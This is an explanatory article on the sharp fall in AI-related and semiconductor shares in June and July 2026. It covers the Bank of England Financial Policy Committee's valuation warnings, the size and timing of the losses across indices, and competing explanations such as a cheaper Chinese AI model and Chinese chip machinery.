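# The July 2026 fall in AI shares and the Bank of England's warning of a sharper correction

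## What were AI shares, and how highly were they priced before July 2026?

In July 2026 the shares of companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI), especially chipmakers, fell steeply and then recovered. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, reviewed the episode in September and judged that a sharper fall was still possible. Its view matters because its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) can make British banks hold more capital against losses, and because a large enough fall in American technology shares would make it harder for British companies to raise money.

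### Indices, corrections and bear markets

A share is part-ownership of a company, and a share index combines the prices of many shares into a single number. Most large indices weight each company by its market capitalisation, which is the price of one share times the number of shares. In an index of two companies worth $900 billion and $100 billion, a 10% fall in the larger company's value lowers the index by 9%, while the same percentage fall in the smaller one lowers it by 1%.

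The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which traders also call the SOX, follows large chip companies whose shares trade in the United States. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies across industries. The Nasdaq-100 covers 100 large non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange and is weighted heavily towards technology. The FTSE 100 covers the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange.

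By market convention, a correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. The Bank of England also uses "correction" for any marked fall in prices, so its warnings of a "sharp correction" do not imply a fall of a particular size. Measuring only from the peak can mislead after a very fast rise. If an index doubles and then loses 20%, it is in a bear market, but anyone who bought before it doubled is still up 60%.

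### Which companies count as AI shares

AI shares are shares in companies whose share price depends heavily on the profits that investors expect from AI. There is no official list of them. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, pay for most AI data centres. In the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC counted five of them: Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Their spending goes to chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Micron, the firms that build the machines for chip factories, and the suppliers of networking and cooling equipment. Data-centre operators sit between the hyperscalers and these suppliers in the chain of spending. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models and buy a lot of computing power, had not yet sold shares to the public when the FPC wrote, though it expected both to do so.

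When a hyperscaler raises its budget, chipmakers' sales rise soon afterwards, but the hyperscaler takes years to earn the money back, if it does at all. Shares in the two kinds of company can therefore move quite differently, as they did in the first half of 2026.

### How investors judge whether a share is expensive

The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its annual earnings per share. Different versions of the ratio use earnings from different periods. For example, if a company's shares trade at £120 and it earned £4 a share over the past year, its trailing ratio is 30. If analysts expect it to earn £6 a share over the next 12 months, its forward ratio is 20. If its annual earnings over the past ten years averaged £3 a share after adjusting for inflation, its cyclically adjusted price-earnings (CAPE) ratio is 40.

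The forward ratio's reliability depends on the accuracy of the profit forecast. The CAPE ratio is designed to smooth out booms and slumps, but it makes a company look expensive when its profits have risen permanently.

The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect for holding shares instead of safe government bonds. If they expect 7% a year from shares and a government bond pays 4%, the premium is 3 percentage points. Analysts can't observe what investors expect, so they have to estimate it, and the Bank of England often uses the excess CAPE yield. This is the earnings yield (1 divided by the CAPE ratio) minus the bond yield after inflation. A market with a CAPE ratio of 40 has an earnings yield of 2.5%, so if government bonds pay 2% above inflation, the excess yield is half a percentage point. A low figure means that investors accept little extra reward for the risk of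 shares. They may be right to do so if earnings are about to grow quickly, but the measure alone isn't enough to tell whether they are.

### The climb in the first half of 2026

The PHLX index of chip shares gained 87.8% between the end of March and the end of June 2026, its largest quarterly rise in records that go back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). The index had more than doubled since January, and nearly all of that gain came after March. With one day of the quarter left, Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks’ Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026) put the gain at 81% for the quarter and 94% for the year, which implies a rise of only about 7% in the first three months.

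The fund manager Vanguard gave a slightly lower figure for the same index, a gain of 93% rather than a doubling over the six months to 30 June. The daily figures in Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) support the doubling, since they show the index up 94% with one day to go, before it rose another 3.9% on 30 June.

The wider market rose far less. The Nasdaq-100 gained 25% and the S&P 500 14% in the quarter, according to the same Advisor Perspectives count. *The 20 best-performing stocks in the S&P 500* (van Doorn and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 rose 9.5% over the whole half-year, a good but not extreme gain compared with an average of 12.8% a year over the previous decade.

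Gains were uneven even among AI shares. Vanguard found that AI companies other than the hyperscalers returned 100% in the half-year, while the "Magnificent Seven" (Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia) returned minus 1%. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), investors who sold hyperscalers' shares early in the year worried about how much these companies needed to borrow and whether their spending on AI would earn enough. Investors thus preferred the companies that received this spending to the hyperscalers themselves. That preference can last for a while, but the chipmakers' sales depend on the hyperscalers continuing to spend.

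Some chipmakers' shares rose much less than others in the second quarter. Nvidia, the best-known winner of the earlier AI boom, gained 14.7% and Broadcom 22%. Intel rose 216.4% and AMD more than 185%, by Axios' figures, and three makers of chip-factory equipment, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, each more than doubled. Micron, which makes memory chips, gained 242%, according to the Korean daily The Financial News (2026).

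Micron is the clearest example of why enthusiasm alone was unlikely to explain the rise in AI shares. AI data centres need large amounts of memory, and new factories take years and a lot of money to build, so supply could not keep up and memory prices rose sharply. The company earned $1.91 a share in the quarter that ended in May 2025 and $25.11 in the same quarter a year later. Axios put the rise in its share price over 12 months at 836.5%. The share price therefore rose about ninefold while quarterly earnings rose about thirteenfold, making the share nearly 30% cheaper relative to its latest quarterly profit than a year earlier.

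A low ratio based on peak profits is a poor guide to whether a share is cheap, and these profits came from a shortage. Memory chips had long been a commodity business, and memory prices and earnings can fall once new factories open or the hyperscalers order less.

The same caution applies to the market as a whole. Van Doorn and Nguyen attributed the year's rise to increases in analysts' estimates of earnings over the coming 12 months, which are used in forward price-earnings ratios. When forecasts rise as fast as prices, these ratios stay the same, even if the forecasts are too high.

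By June some of the people trading these shares were nervous. Axios described a "bloodbath" in chip shares early in the month. In the last full week of June, Micron's shares fell 13% in a day, then rose 16% a couple of days later after the company reported earnings. "Now people are asking if this is sustainable," the Cantor Fitzgerald analyst CJ Muse told Advisor Perspectives.

According to Axios, scholars of past booms have found a few signs that help identify the ones that later collapse: companies issuing a lot of new shares, rising volatility, accelerating gains, and newer companies outperforming older ones. The first three were clearly present in the first half of 2026. Alphabet alone raised just under $85 billion by selling shares in the second quarter, and SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, had just completed the largest initial public offering in history. The fourth sign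 is harder to find, because Intel, AMD, Micron and Applied Materials, which led the rally, are all decades old.

### The Financial Policy Committee

The Bank of England had been watching this market for some time through its Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The committee was set up after the British government had to rescue banks in 2008, when policymakers concluded that somebody had to oversee the financial system as a whole, not just each bank separately. It began work in interim form in 2011 and has had a legal footing since April 2013. According to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee* page, it normally has 13 members: the governor and five other senior Bank officials, five outside experts, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and a non-voting Treasury representative.

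The FPC can give binding directions to the FCA, which regulates financial markets and firms' conduct, and to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) explains that Parliament has limited these directions to banks' capital requirements for lending to particular sectors, the minimum ratio of their capital to their total exposures, and limits on mortgage lending. The FPC can also make recommendations on a wider range of subjects. The PRA and FCA must comply with these or explain publicly why they will not, but other bodies have no legal duty to respond.

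Every quarter it also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can draw on in bad ones. The rate in June 2026 was 2%, so a bank with £100 billion of British exposures, weighted by risk, had to hold £2 billion in the buffer.

The FPC cannot control the price of a chip share in New York, but it can make sure British banks would survive a fall, and it can issue public warnings. Bennett and colleagues counted such warnings as a tool in their own right because they sometimes persuade firms to cut their risks without a new rule. They added that the years before 2008 had shown that warnings alone are not always enough.

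The FPC publishes these warnings in two kinds of document. After each of its four yearly meetings, it publishes a record summarising what the members judged and decided. Twice a year it also publishes a much longer Financial Stability Report (FSR), which contains the data, charts and staff analysis behind the judgements. The July 2026 FSR is 130 pages long. The committee looked back on the July fall at its September meeting, for which it published only a record.

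FPC members also answer to Parliament. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 14 July lists the governor, Andrew Bailey, and three other members as witnesses on the Bank's stability reports.

### What the FPC made of the prices

In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the committee called share valuations stretched on a number of measures. That December, the Bank likened American valuations to those before the dot-com bubble burst, as the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported. In March 2026 it described AI companies' valuations as "particularly stretched". Prices kept rising. By 25 June the PHLX index had risen 97% since the start of the year, and an investor who sold chip shares on the December warning would have missed nearly all of that gain. The FPC does not try to time markets, and this record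 is a reason to read its warnings more as statements about how far prices could fall than about when.

By the July report, the excess CAPE yield on the S&P 500 had edged down towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. When the Bank of England excluded the 30 shares in the index that AI affects most, the yield was still around its lowest since 2007. High prices were therefore not limited to those shares, and the rest of the American market was expensive too.

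CAPE uses a decade of past earnings, so it is bound to look absurdly high for a company like Micron. To address this, the FPC also compared prices with the earnings that analysts expected three years ahead. The excess yield was still low by historical standards, even though good first-quarter results had pushed the forecasts up. This is stronger evidence than CAPE because it allows for a good deal of growth, but it leaves out profits beyond the third year, when believers in AI would expect most of the gains.

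The FPC was just as concerned about how much of the market depended on AI. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 by value in June 2026, up from about a quarter at the end of 2022. Bank staff used the index's June 2026 membership for both dates, so the increase reflects growth in these companies' market value, not the addition of new companies. The S&P 500 accounts for about half the value of the world's listed shares, so its AI companies represented roughly a quarter of the world's stock market.

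As AI companies came to make up more of the S&P 500, the index became more exposed to a fall in their shares. If AI shares fall by 20% and all other shares hold steady, the index loses 5% when AI companies make up a quarter of it, and 10%, enough to count as a correction, when they make up half. Savers with ordinary index funds had become large investors in AI, possibly without noticing. British indices had much less direct exposure, but the FPC expected a fall in America to affect Britain through the cost and availability of finance.

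The committee accepted that forecasts of strong long-term growth supported the prices and that the usual ratios do not capture such growth well. But it noted that the forecasts depended on several assumptions.

One assumption was that the industry could build what it had planned. Data centres need chips, electricity and water, and the chips need silicon wafers and the specialised machines that print circuits on them. Much of the semiconductor supply chain is in East Asia, and only a few companies can do the work for many parts of it, so a disruption in one place could delay the rest of the chain.

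The forecasts also assumed that customers would adopt AI systems and pay for them. For that to happen, the systems have to do useful work accurately, at scale and at an acceptable price. The FPC noted that long, complicated jobs use far more computing than short ones, which could make them too expensive for many businesses. It added that companies may take a while to trust even a capable system. Such a delay matters to shareholders because a technology can work as promised and still bring in its revenue years later than investors had priced in.

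In 2025 the investment AI companies needed overtook the cash they generated, and they turned to outside finance. In December 2025 analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion on capital investment in 2028; by June 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion. Some of the finance was also circular, meaning that a technology company invested in an AI company, which spent the money on the technology company's products. The sales were real, but the seller had funded part of the demand, and that demand could vanish if the seller stopped investing.

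These assumptions depend on one another. Lenders will finance data centres only while they expect customers, and customers can adopt AI widely only if somebody builds the data centres. Nearly every other company in the chain depends on the hyperscalers' spending for its sales. The Bank of England therefore warned that one piece of bad news could lead investors to cut their earnings forecasts for many AI companies at once. It also warned that the growing use of borrowed money to buy shares could make the resulting fall worse, but it did not estimate the probability of either.

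Bailey made a related point in October, when he told the BBC that everybody in AI was "currently priced to be a winner". He said that not everybody had won in past booms, and mentioned Netscape. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Bailey warns the AI boom could bring market shocks* (2026) summarises the interview. On this view, even if AI did very well, many AI shares could still be worth less than their owners had paid.

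The FPC agreed its July judgements on 26 June, using market data that mostly ran to the day before, and published them on 7 July. The judgements therefore predate both the last jump in chip shares, on 30 June, and the July fall. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) warns most plainly that a change in what investors expected of AI's adoption or profitability "could trigger sharp adjustments in asset prices".

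## How far did AI shares fall, and on which days?

The PHLX Semiconductor Index fell between 28% and 29% from its record close on 22 June 2026 to its low on 29 July. South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, lost 39% over almost the same weeks. Both falls were large enough to count as bear markets. The Nasdaq-100 lost about 10%, just enough to count as a correction, and the S&P 500 lost much less.

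Most of the fall came on a few days. The chip index lost 11% in the first two sessions of July, fell more slowly until 17 July, and had lost almost another 10% by 29 July.

### The first drop, on 23 June

On Tuesday 23 June the KOSPI fell nearly 10%. American chip shares fell later that day, and by the afternoon the memory makers Micron and SanDisk were down more than 10%, according to ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026). Nvidia was down 3%, the Nasdaq 1.4% and the S&P 500 nearly 1%. July followed much the same pattern, with the heaviest losses in Korea and among memory makers, smaller losses at Nvidia and the smallest in the wider market.

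Steve Sosnick of the trading firm Interactive Brokers told ABC News, "Today is a downdraft, not a crash," and for a week that seemed right. By 30 June the PHLX index had recovered to within about 3% of its record. The KOSPI recovered less and ended the month 7% or 8% below its record.

### The first two days of July

The PHLX index fell 6.3% on Wednesday 1 July and 5.4% on Thursday 2 July (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). The 12% in the title comes from adding the two falls, but the second fall started from a lower level, so the index lost 11.4% over the two days.

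Micron lost more than 10% on the Wednesday alone. SanDisk, Applied Materials and Lam Research each dropped roughly 10%, and Intel and Marvell about 9%. Several of these companies had led the previous quarter's rally. American markets then closed for Independence Day.

### The slide to 17 July

Selling resumed in Seoul the following week. On 7 July the KOSPI fell 4.9% to 7,656.31, even though Samsung Electronics announced record earnings that day (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI tumbles as Samsung's record earnings fail to lift market*). It fell about another 5% the next day. By then, according to The Financial News, Samsung's shares were 26% below their peak, and those of SK Hynix, the other big Korean memory maker, were 30% below theirs.

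The falls were worse on Monday 13 July, when the KOSPI fell 8.95% to 6,806.93, Samsung 10.7% and SK Hynix 15.4%, as Lee (2026) reported in *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off*. SK Hynix's drop was its largest in one day on record, and came just after its shares' successful debut in New York.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and others design, also beat expectations on 16 July and raised its forecasts, but its shares then closed 7% down. In Tokyo on 17 July, shares in the memory maker Kioxia fell 16%, which left them at half their price of a month before. Kioxia had been Japan's most valuable company earlier in the year.

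The PHLX index fell 1.6% in New York that day and entered a bear market, conventionally defined as a fall of at least 20% from a peak. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) put the index 20% below its peak. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), using figures from Dow Jones Market Data, put it 21% below its record of 22 June.

Dow Jones Market Data counted six bear markets, or falls of more than 20%, in the PHLX chip index over the previous ten years, against two in the S&P 500. Chip shares swing more than the market as a whole, so a given percentage fall in the chip index is weaker evidence of a crisis than the same fall in the wider market.

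### The last week of July

Korea's steepest falls came on Tuesday 28 July, after a lull. The KOSPI dropped 10.84% to 6,023.63, according to *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee, 2026). SK Hynix lost 14.7% and Samsung 13.4%. In Tokyo, the Nikkei fell 4%.

On 28 July the Nasdaq-100 fell to 10% below its record within the first half-hour of trading in New York. Talk Radio 1190's *Nasdaq-100 Dips Into Correction As Global Chip Stocks Plunge* (2026), which drew on reports by NBC and CNBC, dated the correction to that day. Share prices outside the chip sector then rose, and the S&P 500 finished 0.2% up. The next afternoon International Business Times' *Tech Stocks Slide As Nasdaq 100 Nears Correction* (2026) described the index as only approaching a correction. The two articles probably differ because the first counts prices during the day and the second counts only closing prices. If prices during the day count,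 the index entered a correction on 28 July by a very small margin.

American chip shares reached their low on Wednesday 29 July, when the PHLX index closed more than 5% down. In Seoul, the KOSPI fell as much as 12.6% during the day before recovering to close 5.98% lower at 5,663.24, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 6 pct, trigger consecutive trading halts* (2026). Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when an index has been down more than 8% for over a minute. For the first time, these circuit breakers halted trading on both the main market and the KOSDAQ, the market for smaller companies, on two consecutive days.

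The KOSPI reached its low on 30 July, a day after the PHLX index, because Seoul closed before New York opened and American chip shares rebounded. The KOSPI fell another 1.2% that day to 5,593.56. Korean shares followed the rebound on 31 July, rising 17.9%.

### From peak to trough

The table sets out the falls. Not every row starts from a record high, so the dates matter as much as the percentages.

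| Index or share | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 22 June (record) | 29 July | −28% to −29% |
| KOSPI | 22 June (record) | 30 July | −39% |
| Nasdaq-100 | June record | 28 July, during trading | −10% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 16 July | 29 July | −5.6% |
| S&P 500 | 16 July | 29 July | −2.9% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 2 July (record) | 29 July | −2.5% |
| SK Hynix | 30 June | 29 July | −40% or more |
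| Samsung Electronics | 30 June | 29 July | −37% or more |
| Micron | late June | late July | more than −30% |
| TSMC | one session, after its 16 July results | | −7% |
| Nvidia | 23 June | 17 July | about +2% |

The figure for the PHLX index is calculated from three reports. On 17 July the index was 18.2% below its end-June level, according to the Taiwanese financial site Anue (2026), and 20% or 21% below its record. The record was therefore 2% to 4% above the end-June level. On 30 July the index rose 8.19%, which cut its loss for the month to 20%, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). Before that rise, the index must have been about 26% below its end-June level, or 28% to 29% below its record.

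Kim Hyun-ju (2026) reported in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo that the KOSPI lost 39% in 38 days. Thirty-eight days before 30 July is 22 June, the day of the PHLX record.

The S&P 500 and Nasdaq Composite figures use closing prices from Xinhua's market reports, including *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (2026). They start from 16 July, the day before chip shares entered their bear market. Both falls would be somewhat larger if measured from the indexes' record highs. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell about twice as far as the S&P 500 over those two weeks.

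The figures for the Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are minimums. *Major global selloff in chip stocks* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) reports that by 28 July each had lost more than a third of its value since the start of the month. The source is partisan and dates the 28 July falls to Monday instead of Tuesday, but the sizes it gives fit the other reports. On 29 July SK Hynix lost another 9.6% and Samsung 5.2%. Their losses from their June peaks were probably larger still, given how far both shares had fallen by 8 July. The falls on 13, 28 and 29 July alone cut SK Hynix's share price by 35%.

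*Chip Stocks Lose $1 Trillion Of Value As A.I. Trade Reverses*, an article on the investor site Baystreet.ca, reported that Micron, SanDisk and Intel had each lost more than 30% in a month. This is easy to believe for Micron, which was among the worst-hit large American technology shares in a MarketWatch ranking cited by Anue. It had lost over 25% in July by the 17th, and it fell as much as 8.9% on 28 July. SanDisk's shares had lost over half their value in July by then, so "more than 30%" understates their fall.

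Nvidia, the world's most valuable chip company, rose slightly even as the chip index fell into a bear market. It was up 8% for the year on 23 June and 10% on 17 July, according to two ABC News reports, the second of which is *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026). Nvidia had also risen far less than Micron and Intel in the spring, and in general the shares that had climbed fastest fell furthest. This suggests that the selloff reversed unusually large gains in memory and other chip shares, and that investors had not turned against every company that sells to AI data centres.

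### Why monthly figures look smaller

Many reports gave the loss for July, which was much smaller than the loss from peak to trough. The KOSPI shows how large the gap can be:

| Date | KOSPI at the close |
|---|---|
| 22 June | about 9,170 |
| 30 June | about 8,480 |
| 30 July | 5,593.56 |
| 31 July | 6,595.45 |

The index lost 39% from 22 June to 30 July, and 34% from 30 June to 30 July. It lost 22.2% over the whole of July, its worst month since October 2008, according to Kim Hyo-jin (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. The monthly figure is smaller because it excludes the losses of late June and includes the rebound on 31 July, which reduced the month's loss by almost 12 percentage points.

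That rebound recovered only about 28% of the points lost since the peak. After a 39% fall, an index has to rise 64% to get back to where it started.

Figures for chip funds caused similar confusion. The VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH) is a large fund that holds 25 big chip companies. On 17 July, when the PHLX index was at least 20% below its record, ABC News reported that SMH was down only 9.5% from a month earlier. The figures differed partly because, a month earlier, chip shares had not yet made their last climb to the June peak, and partly because SMH puts more of its money into Nvidia, which had barely moved. By 28 July the fund had lost more than 17% that month, which CNBC called its worst since 2022. SMH's figures alone made the fall look much milder than it was for owners of Micron or SK Hynix.

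### Why losses in dollars can mislead

Baystreet.ca reported that the largest chip companies had lost $1 trillion in market value. A loss measured in dollars partly reflects how big the companies are. Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion in late June, so its 3% fall on 23 June removed about $144 billion. AMD, worth about $800 billion in mid-July, would have had to fall 18% to lose as much.

The total also depends on which companies are included. South Korea's main market, the KOSPI, lost about 2,000 trillion won in just over a month, according to Kim Yu-a (2026) in Segye Ilbo. That is nearly $1.4 trillion at the exchange rate of 29 July, and it doesn't include the heavy falls of 28 and 29 July. Samsung and SK Hynix make up more than half of the KOSPI, so counting them alongside American chip companies changes the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

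Exchange rates also distort the figures. The KOSPI fell 16.8% in won between 13 and 29 July, but the won strengthened from about 1,500 to 1,447 to the dollar, so an American holding the index lost only about 14% in dollars.

The fall in market value overstates how much of their own money investors lost, because shares had risen so much earlier in the year. The PHLX index had doubled in the first half of the year, and at its low on 29 July it was still nearly 50% above its level at the start of January. The KOSPI was up by about a third. SanDisk had lost more than half its value in July but still cost about four times as much as at New Year. The people who lost money were mainly those who had bought in May or June and those who had borrowed to buy.

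### What did not fall

On 2 July, the PHLX index fell 5.4%, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed at a record 52,900. The Dow tracks 30 large American companies from many industries, and a 5% jump in Apple's shares helped it that day. All three major American indices finished the week higher. Constantin described investors moving money from companies that build AI infrastructure to companies that sell business software, which had been less popular during the chip rally.

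Other parts of the market did well too. Shares in the S&P 500's financial companies closed at record highs on 15 and 16 July after banks reported strong earnings. By then the Dow's index of transport companies was up more than 30% for the year, and a fund of retailers' shares was near its highest level since early 2022. On 28 July, one of the worst days for memory-chip makers, the Dow gained more than 500 points.

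This is good evidence that investors were moving money within the American stock market and not simply leaving it. But on 17 July shares fell in 10 of the S&P 500's 11 sectors, with energy the only exception, and on 29 July the main American indices all closed sharply lower. By then the Dow was 2.5% below its record of 2 July.

The fall was much broader in South Korea. Of the 2,645 companies on the country's two main markets, 70% had a lower share price at the end of July than at the end of June. The KOSDAQ fell 21.4%, almost as much as the KOSPI. Samsung and SK Hynix did most to pull down the KOSPI, but companies outside the chip industry fell too. Shares in Kolon TissueGene, a biotechnology company, fell 86%, the most of any company in July, after disappointing results from a trial of its arthritis treatment.

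## What set off the fall?

No single event set off the fall. By 2 July, the PHLX index was already about 14% below its record, which was half of its eventual loss. No news from the first days of July looks big enough to explain the falls at the start of the month. Many reports blamed Kimi K3, a cheap and capable Chinese AI model, but it only came out on 16 July, and other news from China better explains the falls in late July.

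| Dates | Main news at the time |
|---|---|
| 1–2 July | A weak American jobs report; investors moving money from chips to software |
| 7–13 July | Record earnings at Samsung; new American strikes on Iran |
| 16–17 July | TSMC's results; the launch of Kimi K3 |
| 27–29 July | A report of Chinese-made chip machinery; a Chinese memory maker's first day of trading; hyperscalers about to report results |

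### A cheaper Chinese AI model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by the technology group Alibaba, launched K3 on 16 July. Some reports give 17 July, the day Asian markets reacted, but SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* traces the earlier date to Moonshot's own blog and launch post. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) also gives 16 July.

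According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That made it the largest model available for anyone to download and run. Moonshot admitted that K3 was weaker overall than the best American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5, compared with 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The independent tester Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's (2026) summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

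Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens the model produced. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Text that Moonshot's system had recently processed cost $0.30 per million tokens, and the company said this rate applied to more than 90% of the input in programming work. A programming job that sends 10 million tokens, 9 million of them at the lower rate, and gets 200,000 back would cost $8.70, compared with $33 without the discount.

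Estimates of K3's price advantage vary. A self-published column on the Chinese portal China.com (2026) put the cost of a task at $0.94, less than half the cost with Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026) put K3's cost at 60% of the top American models'. These savings are useful but not enormous, and the China.com column noted that K3 cost a good deal more than the models of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that frightened investors in January 2025.

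In the argument that K3 would hurt chipmakers, customers switch to the cheaper model, so American developers lose sales or cut their prices. The developers then have less money to spend on computing, so the hyperscalers need fewer data centres and order fewer chips. InternetUA added that Chinese developers design their models to need less computing power, partly because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. If other developers copied their methods, the industry might need fewer chips than investors had expected.

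Some customers had already begun to switch. The American delivery company DoorDash used Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones. According to the China.com column, JPMorgan called the launch a "DeepSeek 2.0" moment, and an analyst at the data company PitchBook compared K3 to a spark landing in a room full of petrol. Tony Sycamore, a market analyst at IG, said the launch had wiped $314 billion from the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic, ChinaTechNews reported in *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

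But a cheaper model can also raise demand for chips. Total demand for computing is the number of tasks customers run multiplied by the computing each task takes. If the computing per task halves, total demand falls by a quarter when customers run 50% more tasks, but rises by half when they run three times as many. The outcome depends on how many new uses become worth paying for at the lower price, which nobody could have known on 17 July.

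K3's low price also doesn't prove that it needs few chips. Moonshot recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing in AI data centres. At the precision Moonshot chose, the model's parameters alone take about 1.4 terabytes of memory. K3 may be cheap partly because Moonshot accepts a lower profit margin, which would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more directly than Nvidia or Micron.

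Lango (2026), in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, pointed out that the model ran into a chip shortage soon after its launch. Lango writes for a publisher that sells share tips, but the shortage is some evidence against the view that K3 reduced demand. The Taiwanese technology site TechNews (2026) also reported the view that K3 would benefit chipmakers and AI infrastructure. Some investors in Shanghai seem to have agreed. On 20 July shares in SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, rose by as much as 5.4% on expectations that competition between AI developers would increase spending on infrastructure.

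The timing is a bigger problem for the K3 explanation. InternetUA reported that chip shares lost about 10% in the week of the launch, but the PHLX index fell only 1.6% on Friday 17 July. Some American investors may have reacted on Thursday, the day of the launch, but K3 can't explain the losses earlier in the week. In South Korea, two-thirds of the KOSPI's fall from peak to trough had happened by 13 July, three days before the launch.

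K3 probably did matter in Asia. On 17 July share indices fell by more than 6% in Taiwan and 4% in Japan, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026), which ChinaTechNews republished. In New York that afternoon, Nvidia's shares were down only 1.4%, although it has more to lose than almost any company if AI needs fewer chips. Micron was up 3.5% and SanDisk nearly 2%, even though memory makers had led the fall until then.

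The PHLX index also fell about 2% in early trading on 3 August, after Alibaba released its strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, according to the Chinese financial site CFi (2026). Two launches are limited evidence, but they suggest that a strong, cheap Chinese model might take around 2% off American chip shares in a day, compared with a total fall of 28% to 29%.

### Chinese chips and chip machinery

On Monday 27 July American chip shares fell after a report that a Chinese company had begun producing its own immersion lithography machines, according to China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026). ARY News' *Chinese chip breakthrough report brings US stocks down* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, gives the same explanation. These machines print circuits on silicon by shining deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water, which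 allows finer details. They are less advanced than the machines used for the newest chips, but only a few companies outside China had supplied them, chiefly ASML of the Netherlands.

If Chinese chipmakers can buy such machines at home, ASML and its competitors could lose sales in China. Export controls on foreign machines would also do less to stop Chinese chipmakers from expanding. More Chinese chips could then push down chip prices worldwide.

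CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker, made its stock-market debut at the same time. *Chinese Chipmaker CXMT's Trading Debut Hammers Semiconductor And AI Stocks* (Scott, 2026) linked the selling to both events. A listing can raise money for new factories, and investors had good reason to fear new supply because much of the memory makers' profit had come from a shortage.

This explanation is a better fit than K3 for the shares that fell. CXMT competes with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in DRAM, the working memory of computers and data centres. Samsung and SK Hynix shares each fell more than 13% on 28 July, and ASML's fell too, while the S&P 500 finished slightly up. Scott named SanDisk and Marvell among the losers, but the explanation fits them less well, because SanDisk makes flash memory for storage and Marvell doesn't specialise in memory.

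Much of the news was not new, however. Investors knew that CXMT's listing was coming because companies announce stock-market listings in advance. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the full version of K3 became available for download on 27 July, but Moonshot had promised it by that date when it launched the model. The lithography report was the real surprise, and it could plausibly have started the selling. But new machines take years to affect the supply of chips, so the report seems too small to explain a fall of nearly 11% in the KOSPI the next day.

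### Doubts about AI spending

Analysts who spoke to ABC News suggested that investors were nervous about how much companies were spending on AI, fearing that customers would not pay enough for it and that the hyperscalers would then order fewer chips. Share prices can fall on that fear long before any company cuts its spending. Supporters of the spending reply that internet infrastructure also took time to pay off.

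Talk Radio 1190, in an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reports, also gave doubts about returns on AI spending as the main cause of the late-July selling. It said the circular funding of AI companies could make losses worse, and described the fall as a broad repricing of risk rather than a response to one event.

The Bank of England gave a similar explanation in its November Financial Stability Report, pointing to "repeated swings in investors' expectations" about AI companies' future earnings. It said that uncertainty about the pace of data-centre development and about how much AI investment would turn into earnings had contributed to the volatility, and that weaknesses it had already identified had amplified some market moves.

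The Bank talks regularly to banks and investors, so its view deserves more weight than a news site's. But it was explaining several months of price swings, not just July's. Its explanation is also hard to disprove, because nearly any fall in share prices can be put down to investors expecting lower profits, and that doesn't explain why their expectations changed.

Doubts about the hyperscalers' spending don't explain the timing well either. Investors had worried about that spending since the start of the year, and chip shares had doubled anyway. Investors may have grown more cautious as the hyperscalers' results at the end of July approached, but those results can't have caused the falls at the start of the month.

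The explanation also has to account for which shares fell. Nvidia depends heavily on the hyperscalers, but its shares rose slightly between 23 June and 17 July while Micron's fell sharply. The memory shortage could account for some of this difference. If customers want 110 chips and factories can make only 100, buyers bid up the price. If orders then drop to 95, the price can collapse even though sales have barely changed. A small doubt about future spending could therefore reduce memory makers' expected profits more than Nvidia's.

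### Good results from TSMC and Samsung

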